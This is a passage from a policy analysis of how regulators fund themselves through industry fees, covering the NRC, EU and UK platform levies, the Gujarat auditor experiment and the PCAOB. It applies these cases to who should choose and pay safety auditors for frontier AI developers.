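The NRC recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it licenses. Congress first required it to recover 33% of its budget, from fiscal 1987, then at least 45%, and from 1991 about 100%. The share slipped to 90% by 2005 before a 2019 law restored the 100% target, with exceptions. Unlike the OCC, the agency cannot simply spend what it collects. Congress sets its budget each year, and the NRC then calculates fees to match. NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) works through the sum:

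| Step | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Total budget | 971.5 |
| Less work that taxpayers fund | −152.6 |
| Less fees for particular services | −188.2 |
| Billing adjustments | −0.1 |
| Left to raise from annual fees | 630.6 |

Taxpayers sensibly fund some nuclear regulatory work, including homeland security, help for states that regulate their own radioactive materials, and groundwork on rules for new kinds of reactor. They also cover fee discounts for small firms and universities. A similar split between fee payers and taxpayers would suit an AI levy.

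The NRC charges operating power reactors $527.6 million of the annual fees. It divides that equally among 95 reactors, at $5,554,000 each, and adds $325,000 per reactor for the oversight of spent fuel and decommissioning. Because the charge doesn't vary with a reactor's size, at a wholesale price of $40 per megawatt-hour it is just under 2% of the revenue of a 1,000-megawatt plant and almost 4% for a 500-megawatt plant. Like the FDA's flat fee per drug, it takes a smaller share of revenue from higher earners.

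In 2026, a company that asks the NRC for a licence, an amendment or a design approval pays a service fee of $337 for each hour that staff spend on the request. The NRC calculates that rate by dividing $788.9 million of salaries, support and overheads by 2.34 million hours of direct work. Less than half of the $788.9 million is for the people who do the reviews.

About 121 of the direct staff left, mostly through a government-wide resignation scheme, while overheads barely changed. Under the formula, this raised the hourly rate from $318 to $337, so applicants pay more per hour for an agency with fewer reviewers.

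Each dollar that applicants pay in service fees for reviews reduces the annual fees that reactor owners pay by a dollar. In 2026 the NRC expected service fees from the reactor group to fall by $15.5 million, partly because it had become quicker at renewing licences. That drop alone added about $163,000 to each reactor's annual fee.

### Fewer reactors to share the bill

The United States had 104 operating power reactors in 2012 and 92 ten years later. Most of the plants that shut early did so because gas was cheap. If reactors split the 2026 fee total equally, 104 would each owe $5.07 million and 92 would each owe $5.73 million, or 13% more for the same amount of regulation. Each reactor's fee falls when another joins. The Palisades plant in Michigan closed in 2022 and has since returned to the list of operating reactors, which saved each of the other 94 about $59,000.

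Reactors began closing just after the NRC had grown. GAO's *Regulatory Fee Setting Calculations Need Greater Transparency* explains that the NRC hired staff from 2005 to 2010 to handle an expected surge in applications to build new plants. By 2011 it was clear that the surge would not happen, but fees declined little afterwards. Reactor owners were paying for staff who were not yet needed, and GAO found that many owners did not understand how the NRC had calculated their fees.

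Congress responded in 2019 with a cap that, as far as practicable, holds the annual fee per reactor to its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation. Power Magazine reports that the agency's budget has fallen by more than 30% since the mid-2010s and its staff by 25%, as plants retired and applications dwindled. The 2026 fee is $983,000, or 15%, below the cap. Closures raised each remaining owner's share of the bill, but cuts to the total more than offset this. That was good for reactor owners, but its effect on safety depends on whether the work shrank as fast as the staff. Some of the work does not shrink with the number of reactors, since an agency needs the same expertise in metal fatigue for 92 reactors as for 104.

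Unlike reactor owners, hospitals, laboratories and industrial users of radioactive materials can come under state regulation instead of the NRC's, because a state can take over the regulation of most such materials inside its borders. The licence holders then pay the state. Connecticut recently took over, and the NRC's 2026 fees rose in every category of materials users, partly because fewer of them were left to pay. The annual fee for a radiography company, which uses radiation to check welds, rose from $31,700 to $34,300. A single company cannot switch regulators without moving, so its threat to leave is much weaker than a bank's threat to change its charter.

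### The price of reviewing a new design

Hourly billing is hardest on companies trying to license new reactor designs. They pay years before they sell any electricity, without knowing the total in advance. An unfamiliar coolant or fuel takes longer to review than another version of a familiar reactor, so the fee is higher. The first company to propose such a design also pays for the NRC's staff to learn about it, which benefits competitors with similar designs.

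The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank, argued in a report on fee reform that the fee model slows innovation and limits the NRC's ability to write broad new rules and do research ahead of applications, according to Reuters Events' *NRC fees stifle innovation, say operators, analysts*. The mechanism is convincing, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Most of the evidence is testimony from companies and their supporters. A new reactor can also cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop before anyone builds one, and high construction costs probably stopped more designs than the NRC's hourly rate did.

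The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut the hourly rate that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges applicants with advanced reactor designs. NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) put the change into its regulations, and the lower rate took effect on October 1, 2025. These applicants now pay only for the salaries and benefits of the reactor safety staff, not for overheads. In 2026 that is $154 an hour, less than half the normal rate. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Finalizes FY 2025 Fee Rule* (2025) gives the example of a review that would have cost about $9 million and now costs just over $4 million.

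One commenter on the 2026 rule worried that the NRC would recover these overheads through existing reactors' annual fees. It does not, because Congress decided that taxpayers should fund them, at a cost of $19.4 million in 2026. The discount is therefore a fairly cheap public subsidy for new designs. Making older plants pay for their future competitors would have been much harder to defend.

President Trump went further in an executive order of May 2025, which told the NRC to set fixed deadlines and enforce them with caps on fees. The caps took effect on October 1, 2026, and the deadlines are to follow in another rule. The NRC can raise a cap only if the applicant causes the delay. If a review capped at $4 million costs $5 million for any other reason, taxpayers will pay the extra $1 million, not the applicant or other licence holders.

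Even some people who wanted lower fees objected to the caps. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) argued that federal statutes limit the NRC's power to waive charges in this way. The Breakthrough Institute's *NRC Fee Reform Should Improve Performance, Not Impose Rigid Caps* warned that the caps could distort the agency's incentives. Other commenters thought staff might avoid work likely to exceed a cap. The NRC replied that the caps would make reviewers look for the important safety issues early. Both effects are possible, depending on the reviewer. Once an agency stops earning money on a review, its managers have a reason to finish it, and the studies of drug approvals near deadlines are a reason to be cautious about that incentive.

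Reactor owners did little bargaining over either change. They do not negotiate performance goals with the NRC as drug companies do with the FDA. Instead, they can comment on a rule the NRC publishes each year, and the 2026 proposal drew only ten submissions. They influence the agency's size through Congress, where any licence holder can lobby for a smaller budget and so a smaller fee. The White House's programme to shrink the government led reviewers to resign from the NRC, even though licence holders were paying most of their salaries.

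### Leaving, and who is big enough to matter

The NRC seems to depend on its largest payer almost as much as OTS did. Constellation, the largest nuclear operator, runs 21 of the 95 reactors. Annual fees for those reactors come to about $123 million, or 15% of what the NRC has to recover, the same as WaMu's share of OTS revenue at its highest. If relying heavily on one payer were enough to make a regulator timid, we would expect the NRC to be timid.

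The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record does not clearly show that fee funding makes a regulator lenient. The usual complaint about the NRC is that it is slow and demanding, whereas critics called the Office of Thrift Supervision too lax. The obvious difference is that Washington Mutual could have left the OTS by changing its charter and kept its customers, while Constellation cannot take its reactors to another regulator. Constellation could close a reactor, but it would lose the plant's revenue to save a fee worth a few per cent of it, and the NRC would recover the missing money from the other owners.

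The NRC has sometimes been lenient for other reasons. In late 2001 its staff suspected dangerous cracking at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and prepared an order to shut it by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner the cost. The owner would have owed its annual fee either way, so a regulator with the same concern for its industry's finances could have made this mistake however it was funded.

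Banks' ability to leave their regulator has not by itself ruined supervision. Some national banks do leave the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), yet it was stricter with thrifts than the Office of Thrift Supervision had been. Most banks are too small for the loss of one to matter to the OCC's budget, and since 2010 it has been hard for a bank in serious trouble to switch regulators. The effect of exit is less clear at state agencies, whose banks can also leave and whose examiners are more lenient than federal ones. The best study of these agencies attributes the leniency more to local loyalties than to money.

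Fee funding looks most dangerous when a payer is both large and free to switch regulators. Of these cases, only OTS's supervision of WaMu clearly met both conditions, and even there no one knows how much of the leniency was due to the fees. An AI regulator with only about five payers would rely on its largest one even more than OTS relied on WaMu, so its independence would depend heavily on whether a developer could move to a more lenient jurisdiction and keep its customers.

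## Platform fees for online safety in the EU and the UK

Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all develop frontier AI models, already pay a yearly levy towards their own supervision in the European Union. It funds the European Commission's oversight of very large online platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on illegal content and other online harms. The UK sent its first bills for similar work in October 2026. Of all existing levies, these two have the payers most like frontier AI developers. They treat a company with high revenue but no profit in opposite ways, because the EU caps its fee by profit and the UK charges by revenue.

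### From a budget to a bill

The Commission directly supervises any platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. It first has to designate the service in a formal decision, and by December 2025 it had designated 22 platforms and two search engines. The rules for the fee are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023):

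1. By June 30, the Commission publishes an estimate of what supervision will cost in the following year.
2. It divides that estimate among the services by their number of monthly EU users, in steps of 10 million. A service with 45 to 54.9 million users has a weight of 1, and one with 95 to 104.9 million has a weight of 2.
3. It adds up the amounts for all the services that one company provides and compares the total with a cap, which is 0.05% of the worldwide profit of the company's whole group in the previous financial year.
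4. A company over its cap pays only the cap. The Commission divides the remainder among the companies still below theirs, using the same weights, and repeats this until nothing is left over.

Each company sees a provisional figure by the end of September and has two weeks to comment. The final decision comes by November 30 and payment is due by December 31, before the year in which the Commission will spend the money. A company that doesn't send in its accounts loses the protection of the cap.

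### Platforms that owe nothing

A company that made a loss has a cap of zero. Suppose supervision will cost €40 million and three companies each run one platform:

| | Platform A | Platform B | Platform C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly EU users | 90 million | 60 million | 50 million |
| Weight | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Share by users | €18 million | €12 million | €10 million |
| Group's worldwide profit | €100 billion | €40 billion | Loss of €1 billion |
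| Cap | €50 million | €20 million | €0 |
| Fee | €24 million | €16 million | €0 |

Platforms A and B cover Platform C's €10 million, so each pays a third more than its share based on user numbers. If B's profit had been €28 billion, its fee would have been capped at €14 million and A would have paid €26 million.

The EU's first fees, for 2023, depended on profits in 2022. Amazon lost $2.7 billion that year, Snap lost $1.4 billion and Pinterest lost $96 million, so none of them owed anything. Amazon had sales of $514 billion in 2022, and its loss came largely from a fall in the value of its stake in Rivian, an electric vehicle maker. It returned to profit in 2023 and so lost its exemption. Snap also lost money in 2023 and 2024, so it has owed nothing in each of the first three rounds, although Snapchat has roughly 100 million users in the EU.

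The regulation justifies the cap as a measure of a company's ability to pay. Profit is a poor measure of that, as Amazon's case shows. When Meta sued over its fee in early 2024, it complained that loss-making companies paid nothing even if they had many users or took up a lot of the regulator's time. That is a fair criticism of the formula, but Meta may not have been paying their share. Meta put its 2024 fee at €11 million, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). That is almost exactly 0.05% of its 2022 profit of $23.2 billion, so Meta was probably at its cap, and companies with more room under theirs, such as Google, would have made up the shortfall.

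The method would fail if every company reached its cap, because no company would be left to pay the remainder. To raise €55 million, the payers need combined profits of at least €110 billion. Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft each made more than €80 billion in profit in 2024, so this isn't a danger for now.

### Three years of fees

| Charged in | To pay for | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2024 | About €45 million |
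| 2024 | 2025 | €58.2 million |
| 2025 | 2026 | €54.8 million |

Every company paid its 2025 bill on time, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The Commission spent €42.6 million of the €58.2 million it had collected for that year, mainly because it recruited 80 people later than planned and spent less than expected on outside services. The surplus of €15.7 million will reduce companies' fees for 2027. The electricity customers who paid for America's nuclear waste store received no such credit.

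In 2025 the fees paid for about 138 full-time-equivalent staff, roughly as many as work in the whole EU AI Office. About half the money went to other things, including €5 million to the EU's intellectual property office for expertise about infringements on the platforms. A social network that sells nothing might reasonably object to helping pay for that. Taxpayers covered another €3.6 million of DSA work that the Commission could not trace to the designated services, such as general policy guidance and support for supervising smaller companies. American reactor owners and taxpayers split the NRC's costs on the same principle.

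There is little sign that the fee has given the companies that pay it influence over the Commission. By the end of 2025 the Commission had opened 19 formal proceedings against large platforms and search engines, and that December it imposed its first DSA fine, €120 million on X. Unlike the FDA, which negotiates performance goals with drug makers, the Commission doesn't negotiate such goals with the companies. Google, with five designated services, is almost certainly the largest payer, but like the nuclear operator Constellation it can't change regulators without losing its customers. The US government has put much more obvious pressure on the Commission by threatening tariffs over EU digital rules, which it could do however the Commission paid its staff.

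Like New York's levy, the fee doesn't depend on how safe a company is. It does rise with the number of users, but it averages about 2 cents per user a year, too little to make any platform turn away users. This estimate assumes that the designated services have roughly 3 billion users in total, counting people once for each service they use.

### Annulled, but still payable

The 2023 regulation gave each service a weight according to its number of users but did not specify how to count them. Counting them can be difficult. The German fashion retailer Zalando, for example, reported about 83 million monthly users but argued that only some 30 million should count, because it sells its own stock alongside other sellers' goods. In September 2025 the General Court, the EU's lower court, rejected that argument in a case about whether Zalando was a very large platform.

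To set the fees, the Commission wrote a common counting method that used data from outside firms, and attached it to each company's bill. Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 bills, and the General Court annulled them on September 10, 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission's decisions setting the supervisory fee* (2025) explains that the counting method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have put it in a delegated act. A delegated act is a kind of EU rule that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block before it takes effect, but they have no such veto over an individual bill.

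Meta and TikTok's victory was mostly formal, and they did not get their money back. The judges found no error in the obligation to pay. They kept the annulled decisions in force for up to 12 months after the judgments become final so that the Commission could adopt the method properly and issue new decisions.

Both judgments then went to appeal at the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, and the appeals were still pending in March 2026. A judgment is not final while an appeal is pending, so the 12 months do not start until the appeal ends. The Commission sent out the 2025 bills on schedule, two months after losing. The number of companies challenging their bills rose from two for 2023 to three for 2024 and six for 2025, according to the European Commission's list of cases. The six were Meta, TikTok, Google, Amazon, Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat.

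The mistake should be easy to correct, and the General Court's ruling does not threaten the principle of charging platforms. The ruling is a more awkward precedent for New York, whose legislature let its financial regulator decide the entire fee base for AI developers, though American courts would apply different law.

### Ofcom's single percentage

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires online services to protect users, particularly children, from illegal and harmful material. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. The technology secretary wrote to Ofcom in *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* that companies earning revenue from online services should cover the costs of regulation, and she accepted Ofcom's recommendation on the threshold for fees (Kendall, 2025).

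The fee applies to companies with at least £250 million of "qualifying worldwide revenue". This is a company's worldwide revenue from the parts of its services that the Act regulates, mainly those where people see search results, pornography or other users' posts. Revenue from selling phones, for example, does not count. Companies with less than £10 million of qualifying revenue from UK users are exempt.

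Ofcom's calculation is much simpler than the EU's. According to its *Online safety fees* (2025), Ofcom divides its costs by the payers' total qualifying revenue, and each company pays the resulting percentage of its own qualifying revenue. Ofcom planned for a rate of 0.02% to 0.03%, as reported in Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window*, and set the final rate in autumn 2026. At the planned rates, a company at the threshold would owe between £50,000 and £75,000. Any surplus or deficit carries over to the next year.

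For the first year, companies had to report their 2024 revenue by April 11, 2026, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK Online Safety Act fees regime kicks off* (2026). More than 40 did so. Ofcom had to order some companies to supply more information before it sent invoices. It had planned to send the invoices in September but sent them in October, half a year after the charging year had begun.

Many services mix regulated and unregulated parts, and a company has to split the revenue between them on a "just and reasonable basis". According to Ofcom's later advice, some companies had not sent the recommended evidence for their figures or explained why it was missing. Ofcom now reminds companies to show how they split each type of revenue, reconcile the total with their published accounts, and avoid deducting costs they would not normally deduct. An AI levy on revenue from frontier models would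 need similar rules.

### Profit and revenue compared

Meta's and Snap's 2024 results show how much the choice matters. The UK figures below assume that Ofcom charges 0.025%, the middle of its planning range, and that all of each company's revenue qualifies:

| | Meta | Snap |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $164.5 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Profit | $62.4 billion | Loss of $0.7 billion |
| Most it could owe under the EU cap | About €29 million | €0 |
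| UK fee | About £32 million | About £1 million |

On these assumptions, Meta would pay more towards regulation in the UK, which has about 70 million people, than the EU, which has 450 million, could charge it. Snap would pay in the UK but not in the EU.

Revenue is a steadier base than profit because it seldom collapses from one year to the next. One bad investment took Amazon's profit-capped EU fee to zero and raised other companies' bills, although nothing about those companies had changed. Revenue is also harder to dispute. Companies argue about which revenue counts, but under a profit cap they can also argue about every cost they deduct. A company that spends heavily on growth, as several leading AI developers do, will look poor if judged by its profits.

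A fee based on revenue has the drawback of ignoring profit margins. At a rate of 0.025%, a retailer with £10 billion of qualifying revenue and £100 million of profit would pay £2.5 million, or 2.5% of its profit, while Meta would pay about 0.07% of its profit. This disparity may be tolerable at such a low rate, but it would be a serious objection to a levy of several per cent.

Neither the EU's fee base nor the UK's measures how much supervision a company needs. The EU's user count comes closer, since problems on a service with more users affect more people. Profit only caps the fee calculated from that count.

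### Meta's challenge in London

Meta asked the High Court to review Ofcom's approach to fees and fines. According to the court's May order, *Meta Platforms Inc -v- Ofcom* (2026), one judge gave permission for the case in March and another brought the hearing forward from late November. Two judges heard it in mid-October. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, and Epic Games, maker of the video game Fortnite, also took part, according to Hickie (2026), *Ruth Kennedy and Rupert Paines in Online Safety Act JR*.

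Meta's lawyer argued that Ofcom had defined qualifying worldwide revenue too broadly and that companies such as Meta could end up "bearing the vast majority of Ofcom's costs". Meta wants a calculation based on the UK. Ofcom replied that it had "struck a careful balance" (both quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta challenges Ofcom’s online safety fine maths in UK court*). Alexandros Antoniou, a media law lecturer, told Stanciuc that Meta's broadest argument would be hard to sustain. That seems right, since Parliament put the word "worldwide" in the Act.

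Meta is probably fighting more about the maximum fine than about the fee. The Act requires Ofcom to use the same revenue figure for both, as Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2025) explains. The maximum fine is 10% of that revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. At a fee rate of 0.025%, the largest possible fine is 400 times the annual fee, so for Meta it would be almost £13 billion.

Switching to UK revenue would reduce that maximum but might not reduce Meta's fee, because Ofcom would still have to recover the same total and every other payer would switch too. Meta's share would fall only if it earned a smaller proportion of its revenue in the UK than the other payers did on average. According to the journalist Sam Tobin, Meta said in May that a calculation based on UK revenue would still allow the largest fines in British corporate history.

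Legislators could avoid this problem by defining the fee base and the maximum fine separately. A company would then have less reason to spend millions of pounds on lawyers to contest a modest fee. New York's RAISE Act keeps the two separate because its penalties are fixed sums.

In early December, Ofcom was still using worldwide revenue and planned to publish the rate for the next charging year in March 2027.

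### No fee in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has no equivalent of the DSA's supervisory fee, so the AI Office cannot charge the companies whose general-purpose models it supervises. As a result, the same department of the European Commission uses fees from platforms to supervise Google's search engine and taxpayers' money to supervise Google's AI models. The Act mentions fees only for narrower purposes. For example, national governments may have to pay for advice from the Act's panel of scientific experts, and the makers of some high-risk AI systems pay private bodies to assess them.

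In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They would have let the Commission charge applicants a user fee when it assessed certain high-risk systems itself, but they contained no levy on model providers. The negotiations that followed centred on postponing the rules for high-risk systems, and the result does not appear to include a levy.

The AI Office therefore depends on the EU's general budget, including the Digital Europe Programme, a fund for technology projects. The Commission cannot divert DSA fees to it, because the law reserves them for listed DSA tasks. DSA and AI oversight do overlap when a designated platform contains an AI system. Late in 2025, DSA staff prepared an investigation of how X had deployed the chatbot Grok, and the Commission opened it in January 2026. A chatbot might also qualify as a very large search engine.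 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well over the threshold. Even if designated, a provider that made a loss would owe no fee.

To charge model providers, the EU would have to amend the AI Act. An amendment needs a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the Parliament and the member states. The obvious occasions for a proposal are close together. The EU's current seven-year budget, which includes the Digital Europe Programme, ends in December 2027, and the AI Act requires the Commission to assess by August 2028 whether the AI Office needs more resources.

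## Who should hire and pay safety auditors

The European and British platform fees pay for public officials, who decide which companies to investigate. American AI laws and bills rely more on private auditors, and most of them let the developer choose and pay its auditor. This gives the auditor a reason to please the developer, which can replace it the following year. A levy could remove that reason if the money went into a pooled fund and someone other than the developer chose the auditor. The best test of such an arrangement comes from factories in India.

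### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid a credit rating agency to grade them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank that could not get the top grade, AAA, from one agency went to another. Investors relied on the grades, although many of the securities rested on risky loans. Moody's, one of the largest agencies, eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the federal commission that investigated the crisis.

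Payment by the banks was one cause, but the agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once. An agency working for investors could have made the same mistake. In 2011, the economists Günter Strobl and Han Xia isolated the effect of payment better by comparing ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the company-paid agency probably had more business to lose.

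Reformers had more success changing how rating agencies got paid than changing who chose them. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, made the agencies take payment up front, so they no longer lost their fee when a bank rejected a rating. The bank still chose the agency for its next deal. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to new securities, but the final Dodd-Frank Act sent the idea to the SEC, the securities regulator, for study, and the SEC has not set up the board.

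### Auditing factories in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its more polluting plants to hire a certified private auditor every year since 1996. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The rules look strict on paper, since an audit firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and the regulator can withdraw the certificate of any auditor that files false reports.

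Hardly anyone trusted the audit results. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking all the readings at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so evidently many auditors were not taking them all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have this kind of audit, most of them textile factories. For 2009 and 2010, 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. The other 233, chosen at random, came under new rules:

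- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

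The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment tested what happens when a plant neither chooses nor pays its auditor. It did not test a levy on the plants.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% were over it in the repeat readings. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

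| | Plant hired its auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |

Assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so honest firms signing up for the new system cannot explain the difference.

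Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found that it was, on average, 0.21 standard deviations lower at those with assigned auditors. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the four economists' research network, reports this as a 28% fall. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

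The size of the fall is much less certain than the improvement in the auditors' honesty, because a few plants in the comparison group had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimated effect almost in half, to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's utilities. For plants less than 50% over the limit, that share was under 10%. Accurate audits changed behaviour where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty. Audits of AI developers would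 similarly need a regulator able to act on the findings.

### Which part of the treatment worked

With only 473 plants, the researchers had too few to test the changes separately, so they introduced them as a package. The experiment therefore cannot show how much each change contributed. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, it can shop for a lenient one even when a central pool pays the fee. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can offer its assigned auditor a bribe with little risk.

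The best clue concerns pay for accuracy, because it started a year after the other changes. Reported pollution at the assigned plants had been falling but jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, which suggests that auditors had still been understating it. This evidence is weaker than the main result, since something else could have changed at the same time. Repeat readings may also matter by themselves, since auditors at the plants that hired their own became more accurate when the colleges had recently checked their work.

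No comparable evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or of the central pool, so I would not cite Gujarat to support a pooled fund unless the fund also paid for someone to check the auditors.

Rotating auditors, which many reformers recommend, did not prevent false reports in Gujarat. The state already limited each firm to three years at a plant, but the plant also chose the next auditor, so a firm with a reputation for leniency could keep finding work.

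Gujarat adopted the reforms across the state in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL stresses that neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials have any say in who audits whom. Its summary gives no figures on how accurate the reports have been since 2015. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that over a longer period the people repeating the readings might collude with the auditors.

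### Paying the accounting regulator but not the accountants

In American financial auditing, the overseer and the auditor are paid separately, and a levy could cover either or both payments. The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 exposed how close auditors had grown to their clients. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work in 2000. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit organisation that inspects auditors and can fine them.

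Companies listed on American stock markets pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board through a compulsory fee that rises with their market value. Brokerage firms have also paid since the Dodd-Frank Act. The SEC approves the board's budget, which was about $400 million in 2025. Unlike the proposed California AI commission, the board cannot fund itself by punishing firms, because its fines go towards scholarships for accounting students.

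None of this money pays for audits. Each listed company chooses its own auditor and pays the bill, although a committee of independent directors has to do the hiring, not the managers. Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and the partner in charge has to change every five years. During the debate over the 2002 law, three former SEC chairmen supported requiring companies to change audit firms too, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The board revived it in 2011 and dropped it after strong opposition from companies and auditors.

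Kalkar and colleagues cite the board's fee as a model for a fund that would pay AI verifiers. The fee is a good precedent for collecting the money, but it does not show that such a fund can hire auditors well, because the board has never hired any.

Inspection has not made company-paid audits reliable. In 2024 the board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. The rate at the four largest firms was 20%. The 39% figure overstates the problem because inspectors deliberately choose riskier audits. Failing to gather enough evidence is also much less serious than inventing a reading.

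The fee has not protected the board from politicians. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, which ended the attempt. In July the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, pushed out the board's chair, Erica Williams. The board's 2026 budget fell by 9%, to about $362 million, and the chair's salary fell by about half. The SEC had appointed a new chair and mostly new members by early 2026.

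The SEC also replaced most of the board after the two previous changes of president, and a 2010 Supreme Court ruling lets it remove members without giving a reason. Companies kept paying the fee throughout, but secure funding did not protect the board's members from removal. An AI overseer with a secure levy could be just as vulnerable to the officials who appoint its leaders and approve its budget.

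### Who chooses the AI verifier

Five arrangements in AI laws and proposals differ on who chooses safety auditors and who pays them. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) is the federal plan of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Auditor must be financially independent |
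| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developer | Developer | Pay may not depend on results |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | Developer, among licensed IVOs | Developer | Government can revoke the licence |
| ARI, final phase | Developer picks one IVO and the government another | Developers, through a fund run by the regulator | Two examinations to compare |
| Kalkar and colleagues | Fund administrator | Companies, through a pooled fund | Companies have no say in the choice |

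Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo a yearly audit by someone competent and financially independent of them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the law names no authority to decide who qualifies. Courts and officials could read "financially independent" to include an auditor that owns no shares in a developer but gets half its income from that developer.

The House text of the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill with the small registration fee, would require every large developer to hire a third party each year to check whether it has followed its own safety framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the payment, or its size, depend on the result.

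That rule stops a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor still wants to keep the client. Suppose an auditor charges $2 million a year and expects to keep the work for another five years. A harsh report would put $10 million of future income at risk, even though this year's fee is safe. Cuomo's agreement with the rating agencies didn't remove this incentive either.

The bill's second check applies only to very large developers, each of which must hire a licensed private verifier (IVO) to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. This part of the bill omits the ban on payment by results, which is odd because a judgement about adequacy is easier to skew than a check on compliance. The Commerce Department would write the conflict-of-interest rules and could add the ban there.

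In other ways the IVO would be freer than the compliance auditor. It would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The compliance auditor's report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to pass on a redacted copy. The government could also order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, the nearest thing in the bill to Gujarat's repeat readings, but the bill does not make clear who would pay for them.

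The bill makes an IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. ARI would allow some protection while government examiners check the same things, and reduce it once the public relies mainly on IVOs. ARI's approach seems better, because the threat of a lawsuit is one of the few things that can make an auditor risk losing the client that pays it.

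#### ARI's two examiners

In ARI's plan, government staff would conduct all the examinations at first, because no healthy market in IVOs exists yet. In a second phase, each developer would also choose an accredited IVO for each type of risk. In the third, the developer would choose one IVO and the government would assign another. The government would conduct some examinations in every phase, and it alone would judge whether a developer's framework was adequate.

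Developers' fees for IVOs would pass through a fund run by the regulator. This would achieve little in the second phase, because a developer that chooses its own IVO can shop for a lenient one even if the fund makes the payment. The real safeguard is the government examination conducted alongside the IVO's. A marked difference between the two would trigger a review, and an IVO that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. Of the AI proposals, this one comes closest to the checks in Gujarat.

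ARI would also limit the share of an IVO's revenue that could come from any one developer, but it doesn't name a figure. A strict limit may be impossible. An IVO that worked only for five developers, and earned the same from each, would get 20% of its revenue from each. A cap of 10% would force it to find at least half its income elsewhere, perhaps from banks or hospitals that use AI. ARI recognises this difficulty and would adjust the cap to the size of the market.

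#### A separate fund administrator

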